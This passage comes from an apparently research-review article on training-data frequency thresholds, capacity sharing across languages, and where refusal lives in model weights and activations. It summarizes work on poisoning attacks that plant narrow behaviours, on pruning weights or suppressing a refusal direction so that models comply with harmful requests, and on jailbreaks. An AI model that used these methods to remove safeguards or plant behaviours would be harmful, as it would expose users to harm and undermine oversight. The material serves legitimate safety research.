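So the number of times a model sees a fact does not determine whether it learns the fact. Above a share of about 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given recall, so the number of appearances needed stayed about the same. Below 40%, the training needed grew much faster as the share fell. At a share of 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted. A longer run might still teach the model the biographies, but learning that slow would be of little use to a developer.

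Each of the 320,000 biographies accounted for less than one token in a million, even though together they made up 20% of the training text. When Gu and colleagues kept only half of the biographies but left their total share unchanged, a model could then learn many of those that remained, as expected if the threshold applies to each fact.

### Planting a calculation

Biographies may be a special case, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict anyone else's. To test a skill instead, Gu and colleagues took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with examples of calculating the slope of a line through two points. They mixed this collection with ordinary web text. Accuracy on new slope problems again stayed low until the model size or the share of math in the mix passed a threshold.

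The models that passed it had learned to calculate. When the math collection made up 40% of the mixture, a model saw fewer than 5% of the 99 million possible problems but solved 60% of problems drawn from the full set.

A second task was to find the largest of 30 numbers. The examples made up about 0.02% of the math collection, or about 0.01% of all training tokens when that collection was half of the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters still reached 60% accuracy on new lists after training on fewer than 3,500 distinct examples. A model of the same size had recalled essentially no biographies when they made up 20% of its data.

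The two results are easier to reconcile when compared by each item's share of the tokens. All the number lists teach one procedure, so that procedure received 0.01% of the tokens, about 160 times the share of a single biography in the 20% mixture. A refusal rule could benefit in the same way if one rule covers most harmful requests. It would still have a threshold, as finding the largest number did. Models that were too small, or that had too little of the math collection in their data, did not learn to find the largest number.

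### Measuring the threshold frequency

To find out how the threshold changes with model size, Gu and colleagues put facts of many different frequencies in one dataset. They divided 10,000 people into 100 groups of 100 and made each group less frequent than the one before, so that the first came up 1,000 times as often as the last. Together, the biographies made up 1% of the training data. For each model, they went down the list of groups until they reached one with recall below 80%, and used its frequency as the threshold.

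The threshold fell as 1/M^1.152, where M is the model's size, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. The measured exponent of 1.152 is fairly close to the predicted 1.283, and the agreement is stronger evidence because the prediction used no measurements of the biographies. If each model had used a fixed fraction of its capacity for biographies, the exponent in this dataset would have been about 1.5.

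Counting facts in the training data of released models is much harder, so the researchers used monthly views of Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for frequency. They tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works of varying fame. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the threshold popularity fell roughly as a power of model size. The slope differed between families, but a line fitted to 30 models also predicted the OLMo family's results well. The trend is much less informative about any one model. When the researchers used it to estimate GPT-4's size from its threshold popularity, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

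### Two invented tasks

Gu and colleagues mostly planted facts, whereas Huang and colleagues planted tasks that could not appear anywhere else in a model's training data. They chose 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a third token follows two of these and indicates whether the first has the lower value. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" indicates that "address" has a lower value than "analyze". In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two, dropping any hundreds. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. They used half for training and kept the other half to test whether a model had learned the hidden values or only memorized examples.

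They added these examples to Dolma, the open text collection used for OLMo. They then trained five OLMo models, with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. The planted task's frequency ranged from 7.8×10⁻³ to 2.4×10⁻⁸. The lowest setting is about one example every 42 million tokens, or one every ten training batches.

Larger models learned the rarer versions much better than smaller ones, on both training and held-out pairs. Modular addition was harder, and only the larger models learned it well enough to solve new pairs, and only at the higher frequencies. To compare model sizes, the researchers used a frequency of 2.4×10⁻⁶ for the comparison task and 7.8×10⁻³ for addition. This difference of more than 3,000 times gives a rough idea of how much more exposure the harder task needed.

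A larger model also predicts ordinary text better, and that alone might explain its advantage. Huang and colleagues therefore compared models at the same loss on ordinary text. When the comparison task was fairly common, at frequencies between 2.4×10⁻⁶ and 2.4×10⁻⁵, models of every size were about equally good at it. At one example per batch (2.4×10⁻⁷), the smaller models matched the larger ones at first, then stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued. Size therefore helped specifically with rare material, as the theory of utility ranking predicts.

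### The update-and-forget loop

Why would a small model stop improving while new examples keep arriving? Huang and colleagues propose that it does learn from each rare example but loses what it learned before the next one. The loop runs as follows:

1. A batch containing the rare task arrives, and the update moves some weights in a direction that helps with it.
2. Batches without the rare task follow. A small model still makes many errors on common tasks, so their gradients are large, and they change the same weights.
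3. By the time the rare task returns, these updates have undone most of the first change.
4. The model starts again from nearly the same place, and the loop repeats.

In a wide model, the loop stops at the second step because the gradients from the common tasks are already weak, so the next rare example builds on the last.

The paper works this out for a single neuron that two unrelated tasks compete for. The neuron's direction is an angle, which is ideal for the common task at 0 degrees and for the rare task at 90. Near 0, each common-task update multiplies the angle by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size, and each rare-task update multiplies it by about 1 + 2η. After G common-task updates in a row, about e^(−2ηG) of the angle remains. If η is 0.01, the neuron keeps 82% of its progress toward the rare task after 10 common-task updates, 14% after 100 and practically none after 1,000. If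 there is a second neuron, each task can have its own.

If forgetting between examples is the problem, the length of the gap should matter even when the total number of examples stays the same. To test this, Huang and colleagues planted N comparison examples together in every Nth batch, with N set to 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so the overall frequency was the same in every run. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps led to a higher loss on the task. They also tracked what happened inside simpler networks trained on regression tasks. With gaps of 1,280 steps, narrow networks briefly picked up the rare task after each batch that contained it and then lost it, while wide networks accumulated what they learned.

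The effect of gaps shows that the order of the data matters as well as its frequency, whereas the ideal learner of the knapsack theory would depend only on the overall mixture. Gu and colleagues found that batch size had little effect on how well models learned their biographies, but they changed it without bunching the biographies together, so the two results don't conflict. Order could be important for safety training, because developers often concentrate refusals in one stage, and any later training without them is a very long gap.

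Huang and colleagues then looked for interference in the gradients. Every 100 batches, they used 100 comparison examples to select the first-layer neurons most involved in the task and to calculate which direction of change would most improve performance on it. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the gradient from the ordinary text in each batch. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

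| Model | Similarity between the ordinary-text gradient and the task direction |
|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the larger model, ordinary text pushed the task's weights in an almost unrelated direction. On batches that contained the task, the similarity of the whole gradient was 0.08 ± 0.02, so the task produced a small but steady signal. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity varied widely from batch to batch, even on batches with planted examples, and most of it came from ordinary text.

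This fits the proposed mechanism but does not quite prove it. A positive similarity means that an update helps the task, so an average of 0.10 does not show that ordinary text undoes what the model had learned. The researchers attribute that average to random collisions, which are more likely in a small model. The gap experiments are more direct evidence of forgetting. But all this evidence comes from tasks designed to have nothing in common with the rest of the data. Refusals probably share features with ordinary text, so updates from that text may support them as well as erode them.

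### Frequency or number of examples

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that planting a narrow unwanted behavior took roughly the same number of documents whatever the size of the model. This result at first seems to contradict the idea of a threshold frequency.

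Much of the conflict disappears once the amount of training data is taken into account, because the larger models in these experiments were trained on more text, as larger models usually are. If a model and its data both grow 20-fold, a constant number of documents means a frequency 20 times lower. With the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, the threshold frequency would fall about 32-fold, so the number of documents needed would drop by roughly a third. Over that range, such a drop is hard to distinguish from a constant number.

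The two accounts differ for a model of fixed size. If learning requires a threshold frequency, adding ordinary text should raise the number of documents needed, but the 2025 paper found that the number did not depend on dataset size. The planted behavior may have been well above its threshold. In that range, Gu and colleagues also found that a model needed about the same number of appearances at different shares of the training data. A narrow behavior takes little capacity and applies in few contexts, so it has little to compete with. The result shows that something very rare can be easy to learn, but not that a refusal policy covering thousands of different harms would be.

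### The missing experiment on refusal and honesty

These studies planted biographies and invented tasks in pretraining data at several controlled frequencies and in models of several sizes. No published experiment appears to have done the same for refusal or honesty, though a few come close.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations to the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The documents made up about 1% of the tokens. On test questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the model chose the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared with 45% without the documents. On questions that the researchers had written no documents for, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Adding about a tenth as much material at the very end worked nearly as well. After post-training, the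 rate was 15.2% with late insertion and 13.2% with insertion throughout. But the researchers tested only one model size, and they list the effect of scale, including whether a fixed quantity of data is enough, as an open question. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes the same gap for the most capable models and describes preliminary experiments to address it.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) planted refusals in the pretraining data, along with harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%, so a later start also meant less safety data. With ordinary sampling, the pretrained models that started later were the safest, which would be unexpected if only the amount mattered. However, the experiment doesn't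 separate the effects of timing and amount, and it doesn't test the effect of model size, since every model had 1.7 billion parameters.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, with safety data making up 10% of the training mixture for both. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) improved in both models, but on a test of misaligned choices, the gain was 2.2 points in the smaller model and 18.2 in the larger. This could be a capacity effect, but two sizes and a single share of safety data are too few to locate a threshold, and other differences between the runs could have contributed.

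Fine-tuning studies have more freely varied the share of training examples that demonstrate a behavior. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reduced refusals from 30% of the examples to 5%. At 5%, the model ALLaM refused 92.4% of harmful prompts, down from 94.7%, while Fanar refused only 79.0%. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) raised the share of abstention examples from 10% to 50% in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model abstained nearly 53% more, and its question-answering accuracy fell by 6.2%.

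There are also signs of a floor in fine-tuning, below which a model fails to learn the rarer behavior. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) trained a model on two incompatible conventions for giving answers. Its score on the less common convention was 0.21 with 720 training examples, 0.05 with 468 and zero with 234. With enough examples of both in random order, the model used each convention about as often as it appeared in the data. When the examples came in separate blocks, changing the ratio of the two conventions had little effect on how often the model used each.

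None of these fine-tuning results measures what it takes to learn a behavior from scratch. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single unlabeled example was enough to make models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters abstain more appropriately when a question lacked necessary information. Before this training, the models' reasoning had often mentioned the missing information. Such a small amount of training must mostly bring out an ability the models acquired earlier.

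A proper test would have to train models from scratch, and a suitable setting exists. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world called MedSafetyWorld, in which drugs and combinations of drugs lead to good or bad outcomes. Asking what a drug does is always harmless, even if the answer is heart failure, but asking which drug would cause heart failure is harmful, and the model should refuse. Harmful and harmless requests therefore share most of their words, and the correct answer is always known. They used this world to compare ways of cleaning and annotating training data, with models of 135 million parameters. After fine-tuning, all of the models refused direct harmful requests.

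To turn it into a test of capacity, researchers could mix the artificial world into web text and vary three things separately:

- the size of the model, from perhaps 14 million parameters to 1 billion or more;
- the total frequency of refusals, over several factors of ten;
- the number of different harms that those refusals cover.

They would then test each model on familiar requests, new wordings, harms for which its training data contained no refusals, and harmless requests that look similar. If refusal behaves like a collection of facts, the threshold should rise with the number of harms, and larger models should learn to refuse rarer ones. If it behaves like one rule, even small models should learn it at low frequencies and apply it to new harms. A mixed result is quite possible, with models learning a crude rule early and only larger models learning the unusual cases.

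The experiment would need two controls. Training each model on the artificial world alone would show whether it is large enough to learn the distinction. Replacing the refusals with a harmless behavior of equal frequency and difficulty, such as answering certain questions with a fixed phrase, would show whether refusals have any disadvantage beyond their rarity.

These experiments would need only modest compute at small scale. Gu and colleagues needed 256 hours on A100 chips to train a 410-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens. Testing four model sizes at five frequencies would take twenty such runs, or at most about 5,100 hours if no model is larger than 410 million parameters. A single run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on faster chips.

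Honesty would need a different design, because the right answer depends on what the model has stored. Researchers could add questions to the biography data about invented people who appear nowhere else in it, with "I don't know" as the answer, and vary how common these questions are. Testing the model on people whose biographies were in the data but too rare for it to learn would be especially informative, because a model might learn to abstain on completely unfamiliar names and still make up a birthday for someone it had seen hundreds of times without remembering the date.

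## Scaling studies of models that share capacity among languages

Researchers have apparently not yet varied the frequency of refusals and model size together, but they have varied the frequency of languages and model size together in many training runs. Languages are the best-measured case of tasks that share one model. A developer can set each language's share of the data precisely and compare the result with a model trained on that language alone. Languages also have a lot in common, unlike the planted biographies and invented tasks, so these studies measure transfer (the help that learning one task gives another) as well as competition.

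### Effective parameters

For *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023), Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues trained more than 200 translation models with about 20 million to 1 billion parameters each, not counting the tables that hold a vector for each token. Most models learned two tasks, such as translating English into German and into Chinese. The first task made up between 0 and 100% of the training examples, and its lowest share above zero was 5%. Each language had at least 600 million sentence pairs, and the team trained the models nearly to convergence, so model size was the main limit on performance.

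At every share, the loss on a task fell with model size N as

L(N; p) = β_p / N^α + L∞

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is. Changing the share changed β_p but had little effect on α or L∞. A language with a small share therefore did worse at every model size, but the part of its loss above L∞ shrank at the same rate as the model grew.

This regularity makes it possible to calculate a task's effective parameters, N_eff, the size of the single-task model that would do as well. Setting β₁ / N_eff^α equal to β_p / N^α gives

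f(p) = N_eff / N = (β₁ / β_p)^(1/α)

If α is 0.3, for example, a β_p 23% higher than β₁ corresponds to half the effective parameters. The fraction f(p) does not depend on N, so by this measure large and small models split their capacity among tasks in the same proportions.

For translation out of English, f(p) was close to p, so a language with a share p of the training did about as well as it would have in a separate model of size pN. Splitting a billion-parameter model evenly between German and Chinese was thus roughly equivalent to training two models with 500 million parameters each. Pairing German with French instead of Chinese made no clear difference, although French is much closer to German than Chinese is.

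Fernandes and colleagues fitted the fraction with

f(p) = p + c₁ · p^c₂ · (1 − p)^c₃

The formula's first term is a strictly proportional split, and the second is a bonus from sharing the model. With its three coefficients fitted, the formula reproduced the trade-off between German and Chinese almost perfectly across model sizes.

### The advantage of a small share

The bonus matters most for a rare task. At a share of 5%, German had more than 3 times its proportional share of effective parameters when the models translated out of English. In models that translated into English, the gain at 5% was more than 6 times. For a model with a billion parameters, that means:

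| Direction | Proportional split at a 5% share | Estimated effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Out of English | 50 million | more than 150 million |
| Into English | 50 million | more than 300 million |

This is broadly consistent with the finding that f(p) is close to p, because the difference between 5% and 15% of a model is small relative to the whole model, even though it triples the rare task's share. The rare task still has much less capacity than it would in a model of its own. If α is 0.3, the part of the loss above L∞ is about 1.8 times as high with 15% of the parameters as with all of them, compared with 2.5 times with the 5% that a proportional split would give.

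The estimates at 5% are also the least certain. Even after a million training steps, these models had not completed one pass through the rare language's data, and the largest had not converged. The team therefore extrapolated the loss of two models in each setting to 2.5 million steps. In a preliminary check, laws fitted to two languages also predicted the results of models trained on three, but this provides little evidence about shares far below 5%.

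Why would a small share get more than its proportion? Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory that accounts for part of it. They extend the Quantization Model, in which a network learns the most frequently needed skills first, to several domains at once. All domains share their most common skills, such as basic grammar, and each has its own long list of specialized skills. If the model learns domain i down to rank xᵢ on its list, the remaining loss on that domain is cᵢ / xᵢ^b. Training minimizes the sum of these losses, weighted by each domain's share hᵢ, subject to a limit on the total number of skills. For large models and domains of equal difficulty, the solution is approximately

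capacity of domain i ∝ hᵢ^(1/(b+1))

Because the exponent is below 1, capacity falls more slowly than the share does. With b = 0.3 and two domains, the formula gives these splits:

| Share of the data | Share of the capacity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 34% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 9.4% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.49% | 4.9 |

The reason is diminishing returns. When the model has reached obscure skills in the large domain, it still has fairly common ones to learn in the small domain. On these assumptions, diminishing returns alone nearly double the capacity of a task with a 5% share. The rest of the threefold gain, and a larger part of the sixfold gain, would have to come from skills that the languages share.

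Dai and Zheng tested their theory on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 kinds of text. On mixtures held out from the fitting, the capacity model alone predicted the losses with an average error of 2.1%, about as good as the best earlier formula (2.2%), which has more than ten times as many free parameters. Adding a term for limited data reduced the error to 1.5%. The good fit shows that competition for capacity can explain most of the pattern, but it does not prove that models contain such lists of skills.

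The finding that f(p) is the same at every model size may not hold for less similar tasks. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained small, medium and large models on a fixed mixture of math and general knowledge. Going from small to large reduced the math loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium. For knowledge, the ratio was 4.3. If each domain had kept a fixed fraction of the model's capacity, and both losses fell with size at similar rates, the ratios should have been about equal. They concluded that the division of capacity changes as models grow. But they measured the losses after only 2,000 training steps, so a difference in learning speed could explain some of the gap.

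### Adding more languages

The curse of multilinguality is the decline in a fixed-size model's performance as it is trained on more languages. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) isolates this effect well in models that read text as images. The researchers kept the data and training compute for each language constant as they added others, yet results on the original four languages fell on all five benchmarks. A larger model trained on the full set of languages more than recovered the losses. It would probably have beaten the smaller models anyway, so the decline at a fixed size is stronger evidence that languages compete for capacity.

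*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studies a narrower task, rewriting informal spellings in standard form. Performance peaked at two or three languages on average and was about 40% lower with twelve, even though each added language increased the total amount of data. When the researchers capped the total, performance fell by 52%. They note that their design cannot separate the effect of too few parameters from that of interference between languages.

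The largest study of the curse is Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure the effect of the number of languages, K, they trained models on evenly balanced mixtures of 4 to 50 languages and fitted the loss on each language with

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

where N is the model's size and D is the number of training tokens in that language. This is the usual scaling formula with the number of languages added to its capacity term (the second) and its data term (the third). They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Quadrupling the number of languages therefore raises the capacity term by about 16%, but it lowers the data term by about 5%, because each language learns something from the others.

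Longpre and colleagues used this law to derive how much a model must grow to serve r times as many languages without a higher loss on any of them. The approach that uses the least compute is to increase the model's size by a factor of r^(φ/α) and the total data by a factor of r^(1+ψ/β). Serving four times as many languages requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens, so each language gets 32% fewer tokens than before. By the same formula, ten times as many languages would require a model only about 1.75 times as large.

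This is much less than a proportional split would require, under which four times as many languages would need a model four times as large. The two studies are not strictly comparable, since one measured translation with abundant data and the other measured general language modeling with a balance of data and model size. But the ATLAS result is evidence against treating a multilingual model as a set of separate models, one for each language.

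Some researchers doubt that the curse of multilinguality is a problem for models of a reasonable size. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English. Going from 25 languages to 400 left the English loss at 2.678 when the other languages appeared in their natural proportions. With extra weight on the rarer languages, it rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. English made up the same large share of the data in all of these runs, so they mainly show that adding many rare tasks does little harm to a common one.

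In another experiment, Foroutan and colleagues held the non-English languages at 90 billion tokens and added English until it made up 60% of the data. The average loss on the non-English languages hardly changed, although their combined share fell from 100% to 40%. The researchers conclude that having enough tokens matters more for a language than having a particular share of the data. With the planted biographies, by contrast, share mattered a great deal even when the number of appearances was the same, but only below a certain level. The results may differ because the languages stayed above that level.

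There is also a theoretical argument that languages need little extra room. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of dimensions needed to represent the same concepts in L languages grows only with the logarithm of L. They attach a short vector for the language to the vector for each concept, such as "dog". Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. The proof assumes that every language expresses the same concepts, and it doesn't cover the parameters a model needs to store each language's vocabulary and grammar.

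Bafna and colleagues also trained small models on up to 100 languages under eight combinations of training and testing conditions. In four of them, representation quality consistently declined as languages were added. In the other four, which mostly kept plenty of data for the languages being tested, at least one measure held steady or improved. Results on the curse of multilinguality therefore depend on whether adding a language adds data or reduces the data for the other languages.

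### Who gains from transfer

Transfer seems to favor rare languages. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) is based on more than 8,400 models of at most 45 million parameters. Adding a billion tokens in similar languages helped a language with a million tokens of its own about as much as 22% more data in that language, but hurt a language with a billion tokens about as much as losing 63% of them. Larger additions eventually hurt both kinds of language, probably because the models were so small.

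Longpre and colleagues measured transfer between pairs of languages in models with 2 billion parameters. They compared a model trained half on each language with one trained on a single language. If the second language neither helps nor hurts, the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens in total to reach the same loss, and the pair scores 0. A positive score means that it needs fewer. Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language. On average, the second language hurt. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and the rest −0.39, meaning they needed 2.23 and 2.39 times as many tokens. Negative scores moved closer to zero in larger models.

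Language similarity mattered in the study by Longpre and colleagues but not in the translation study by Fernandes and colleagues, possibly because the first measured how fast models learn and the second compared models near convergence with abundant data. Training on a related language may help a model learn faster without greatly reducing the capacity it needs.

Studies disagree about how far transfer reaches. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) trained more than 100 models on 23 languages and found that the loss on a language family depended almost entirely on that family's share of the training mixture. For instance, the loss on Romance languages hardly changed when the rest of the mixture shifted between Germanic and Slavic. But *ShapleyLaw* (2026) reports that Japanese data helps with Chinese much more than Spanish data does. Neither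 language is in the same family as Chinese, but Japanese shares a lot of written vocabulary with it. Transfer between two tasks may therefore depend more on what they have in common than on whether they belong to the same category.

### Why these curves are smooth

In all of these studies, performance changes gradually with a language's share and the model's size, whereas the learning of planted facts has sharp thresholds. There are at least three reasons for this difference.

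The first is that languages share structure, so a model with very little German in its training data still learns from other languages that sentences have subjects, names recur and questions get answers. Nothing else in the data helps a model predict a random birthday, so it can only guess if it hasn't stored the date.

The studies also did not test shares as small as those of the biographies that the small models failed to learn, each of which made up less than a millionth of the tokens. He and colleagues fitted their law to shares of 25% and above. The lowest share was 5% in the translation study and 2% in the mixtures behind the ATLAS law for the number of languages.

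Dai and Zheng's theory implies a cutoff below the range that these studies tested. A domain gets capacity for its specialized skills only if the most common of them is worth more than the last skill the model learned elsewhere. Suppose b is 0.3, the domains are equally difficult, and the model has learned a common domain's skills down to a rank 100 times that of the last shared skill. A second domain then needs at least 1/400 of the common domain's share (100 to the power 1.3 is about 400). Below that, the model has only the shared skills to use on it.

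The remaining reason is averaging. The loss on a language combines thousands of words, constructions and facts, and as in the Quantization Model, many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve. In contrast, the biographies in the main planted experiments all had the same frequency, so they became worth learning at the same point. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that in real datasets such as Wikipedia, a mixture of easy and difficult material can hide transitions that still apply to each piece of knowledge. A model can therefore have a smooth curve for a language without having learned any of that language's rarest words.

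### What carries over to refusals

None of these studies tested refusals, but the most reasonable inference is that refusal as a whole is unlikely to be lost just because it is rare, since it can reuse much of what a model learns from ordinary text. If a language that makes up 5% of the training data can use 15 or 30% of a model's capacity, a behavior that has even more in common with the rest of the data might do even better.

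Translation into English may be the closer comparison to refusal, because both turn many kinds of input into one kind of output. But Fernandes and colleagues could not tell whether their larger gain came from sharing an output language or from reading different input languages, so the resemblance could be superficial.

The analogy between languages and behaviors is weaker for the decision to refuse. Languages compete for capacity, but they seldom require different answers to the same input. Even in the models that translated out of English, a marker at the start of each sentence specified the target language, so the inputs differed. A harmful request and a harmless one can be nearly identical and need opposite responses, so a change that improves the response to one can worsen the response to the other. Extra capacity helps only if the model uses it to distinguish the two requests.

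Average loss would also be a poor measure of that decision. Consider a refusal of 50 tokens in which the first token determines whether the model declines. If the model gives that token a probability of 50% instead of 99%, it would comply with about half of such requests, and its loss on the token would rise by about one bit. Averaged over the whole refusal, the increase is only 0.02 bits per token, which would hardly show on a scaling curve.

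Timing also differs, because the language studies mostly trained on all the tasks together, while developers usually add refusals late. Foroutan and colleagues did introduce languages in stages. Each time they added new languages, the loss on the earlier ones rose for a while and then recovered, and the final loss on languages outside the early stages was about the same whatever the order. But the earlier languages stayed in the mixture throughout, so these runs do not show what would have happened if those languages had disappeared from the data, as refusals can in later fine-tuning.

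Researchers also cannot simply calculate the effective parameters of refusal. They would need a comparison model trained only on refusals, and even a tiny one could reach a low loss by refusing everything. For a meaningful comparison, the model would also have to learn from harmless requests, including ones that resemble harmful requests. It would then need much of the same knowledge of language and the world as the model being studied.

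## How much capacity refusals use in trained models

Refusal's effective parameters are hard to calculate, but researchers can search a trained model for the parts that refusal depends on. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's list of numbers separately. The weights in both parts stay fixed after training, while the numbers passing through them, called activations, change with every input. Refusal could therefore be small in the number of weights it depends on or in the number of activation dimensions it takes up.

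### Finding the weights

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how many weights refusals use, based on Llama-2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each weight, the researchers estimated how much removing it would change the loss, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing these weights, fewer than 3% of the total, made the smaller model comply with almost all harmful test requests, while its average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. A second method, which breaks each weight matrix into simple components called ranks, gave a similar result after removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks,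 or about 2.5%.

These figures leave out much of what refusal needs. When the researchers removed the weights that ranked highest for refusals, including those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing only the most important rank lowered it to 38%. So the weights that matter most for refusal also matter for producing sensible text, and the 3% includes only the weights that refusal does not share.

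A small share of a large model can still be a lot of capacity. Three percent of a model with 7 billion parameters is about 200 million parameters. At 2 bits each, they could store the random attributes of about 9 million of the biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

If refusal had a fixed place in the weights, a method for locating it should find the same components whichever set of harmful requests it uses. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods, using ten datasets with each. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components found with all ten datasets by the number found with at least one. For three of the methods, the overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell to 0.37 or less when they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary requests, as was done to get the 3% figure.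 They could not reproduce the results of the fourth method, which looks for whole layers.

Ten random selections of 3% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so these methods find something real. But much of what they find depends on which harmful requests the researchers use. Li and colleagues also tried datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With the methods that score individual weights, the regions overlapped more when the harms were closer in meaning (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). Some weights may therefore be used to refuse particular kinds of harm, which would fit with refusal being partly a collection of separate facts. But a method that scores whole neurons showed only a weak relationship.

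### Copying refusal into another model

Removing weights shows which ones refusal needs. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested which weights are enough to produce it. They took pairs of models with the same architecture, only one of which had safety training, and copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other. In their largest test, the safety-trained model was RealSafe-R1-7B, trained on about 15,000 safety examples. The researchers chose requests that this model refused and the other answered, so copying every weight should produce close to 100 refusals in each column.

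| Weights copied | Refusals of 100 harmful requests | Refusals of 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

A second pair, based on Llama 3.1 8B, also gained more refusals from MLP weights. Across both pairs and three smaller sets of harmful requests, MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights. But the MLPs in these two architectures contain roughly four to seven times as many weights as the attention parts, so the difference per weight could be small, and refusal is not necessarily more concentrated in the MLP weights.

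Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and searched for the most useful combination. Layers 8 to 11, about a third of the way through the models, came first in all six searches. In two of them, the block tied with others on refusals, and the researchers broke the tie by counting other safe answers. By itself, the block transferred far fewer refusals than the full set of MLP weights. It seems to be the most useful single block, with the rest of the refusal behavior spread over many layers.

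The blocks' contributions did not add up, either. In the test with 100 harmful requests, the best six blocks produced 64 refusals and all seven produced 61. How much a block contributes to refusal therefore depends on which other blocks are present, which makes it hard to express the capacity refusal uses as a single number.

Other work suggests that attention matters for refusals. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which disabling one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) made harmful answers 16 times as common. The two results are compatible, because a behavior can depend on a component that contains only a small part of it.

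### One direction or several

The estimate for activations is much smaller. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space. Suppressing that direction made models comply with harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. This worked in models as small as Qwen 1.8B and as large as Qwen 72B. In a layer of width 4,096, one direction uses at most 1/4,096 of the available dimensions.

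But a direction can represent the result of a computation without containing the whole computation. A credit score, for example, is a single number calculated from a long financial history. Similarly, the refusal direction may represent a result that much of the network helped to compute.

Later studies found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two of these studies, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal.

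A single direction also leaves some refusals unexplained. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), researchers made eight models refuse more often by adding text to the end of requests. Counteracting each model's refusal direction removed 41% to 92% of the increase. Random directions of the same strength had almost no effect, so the refusal direction matters, but in some models it accounts for less than half of the increase.

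In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some were refusals to produce hate speech or help with crimes, while others were unrelated to harm, such as declining a request that was incomplete or that the model lacked the means to carry out. In the model they examined most closely, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

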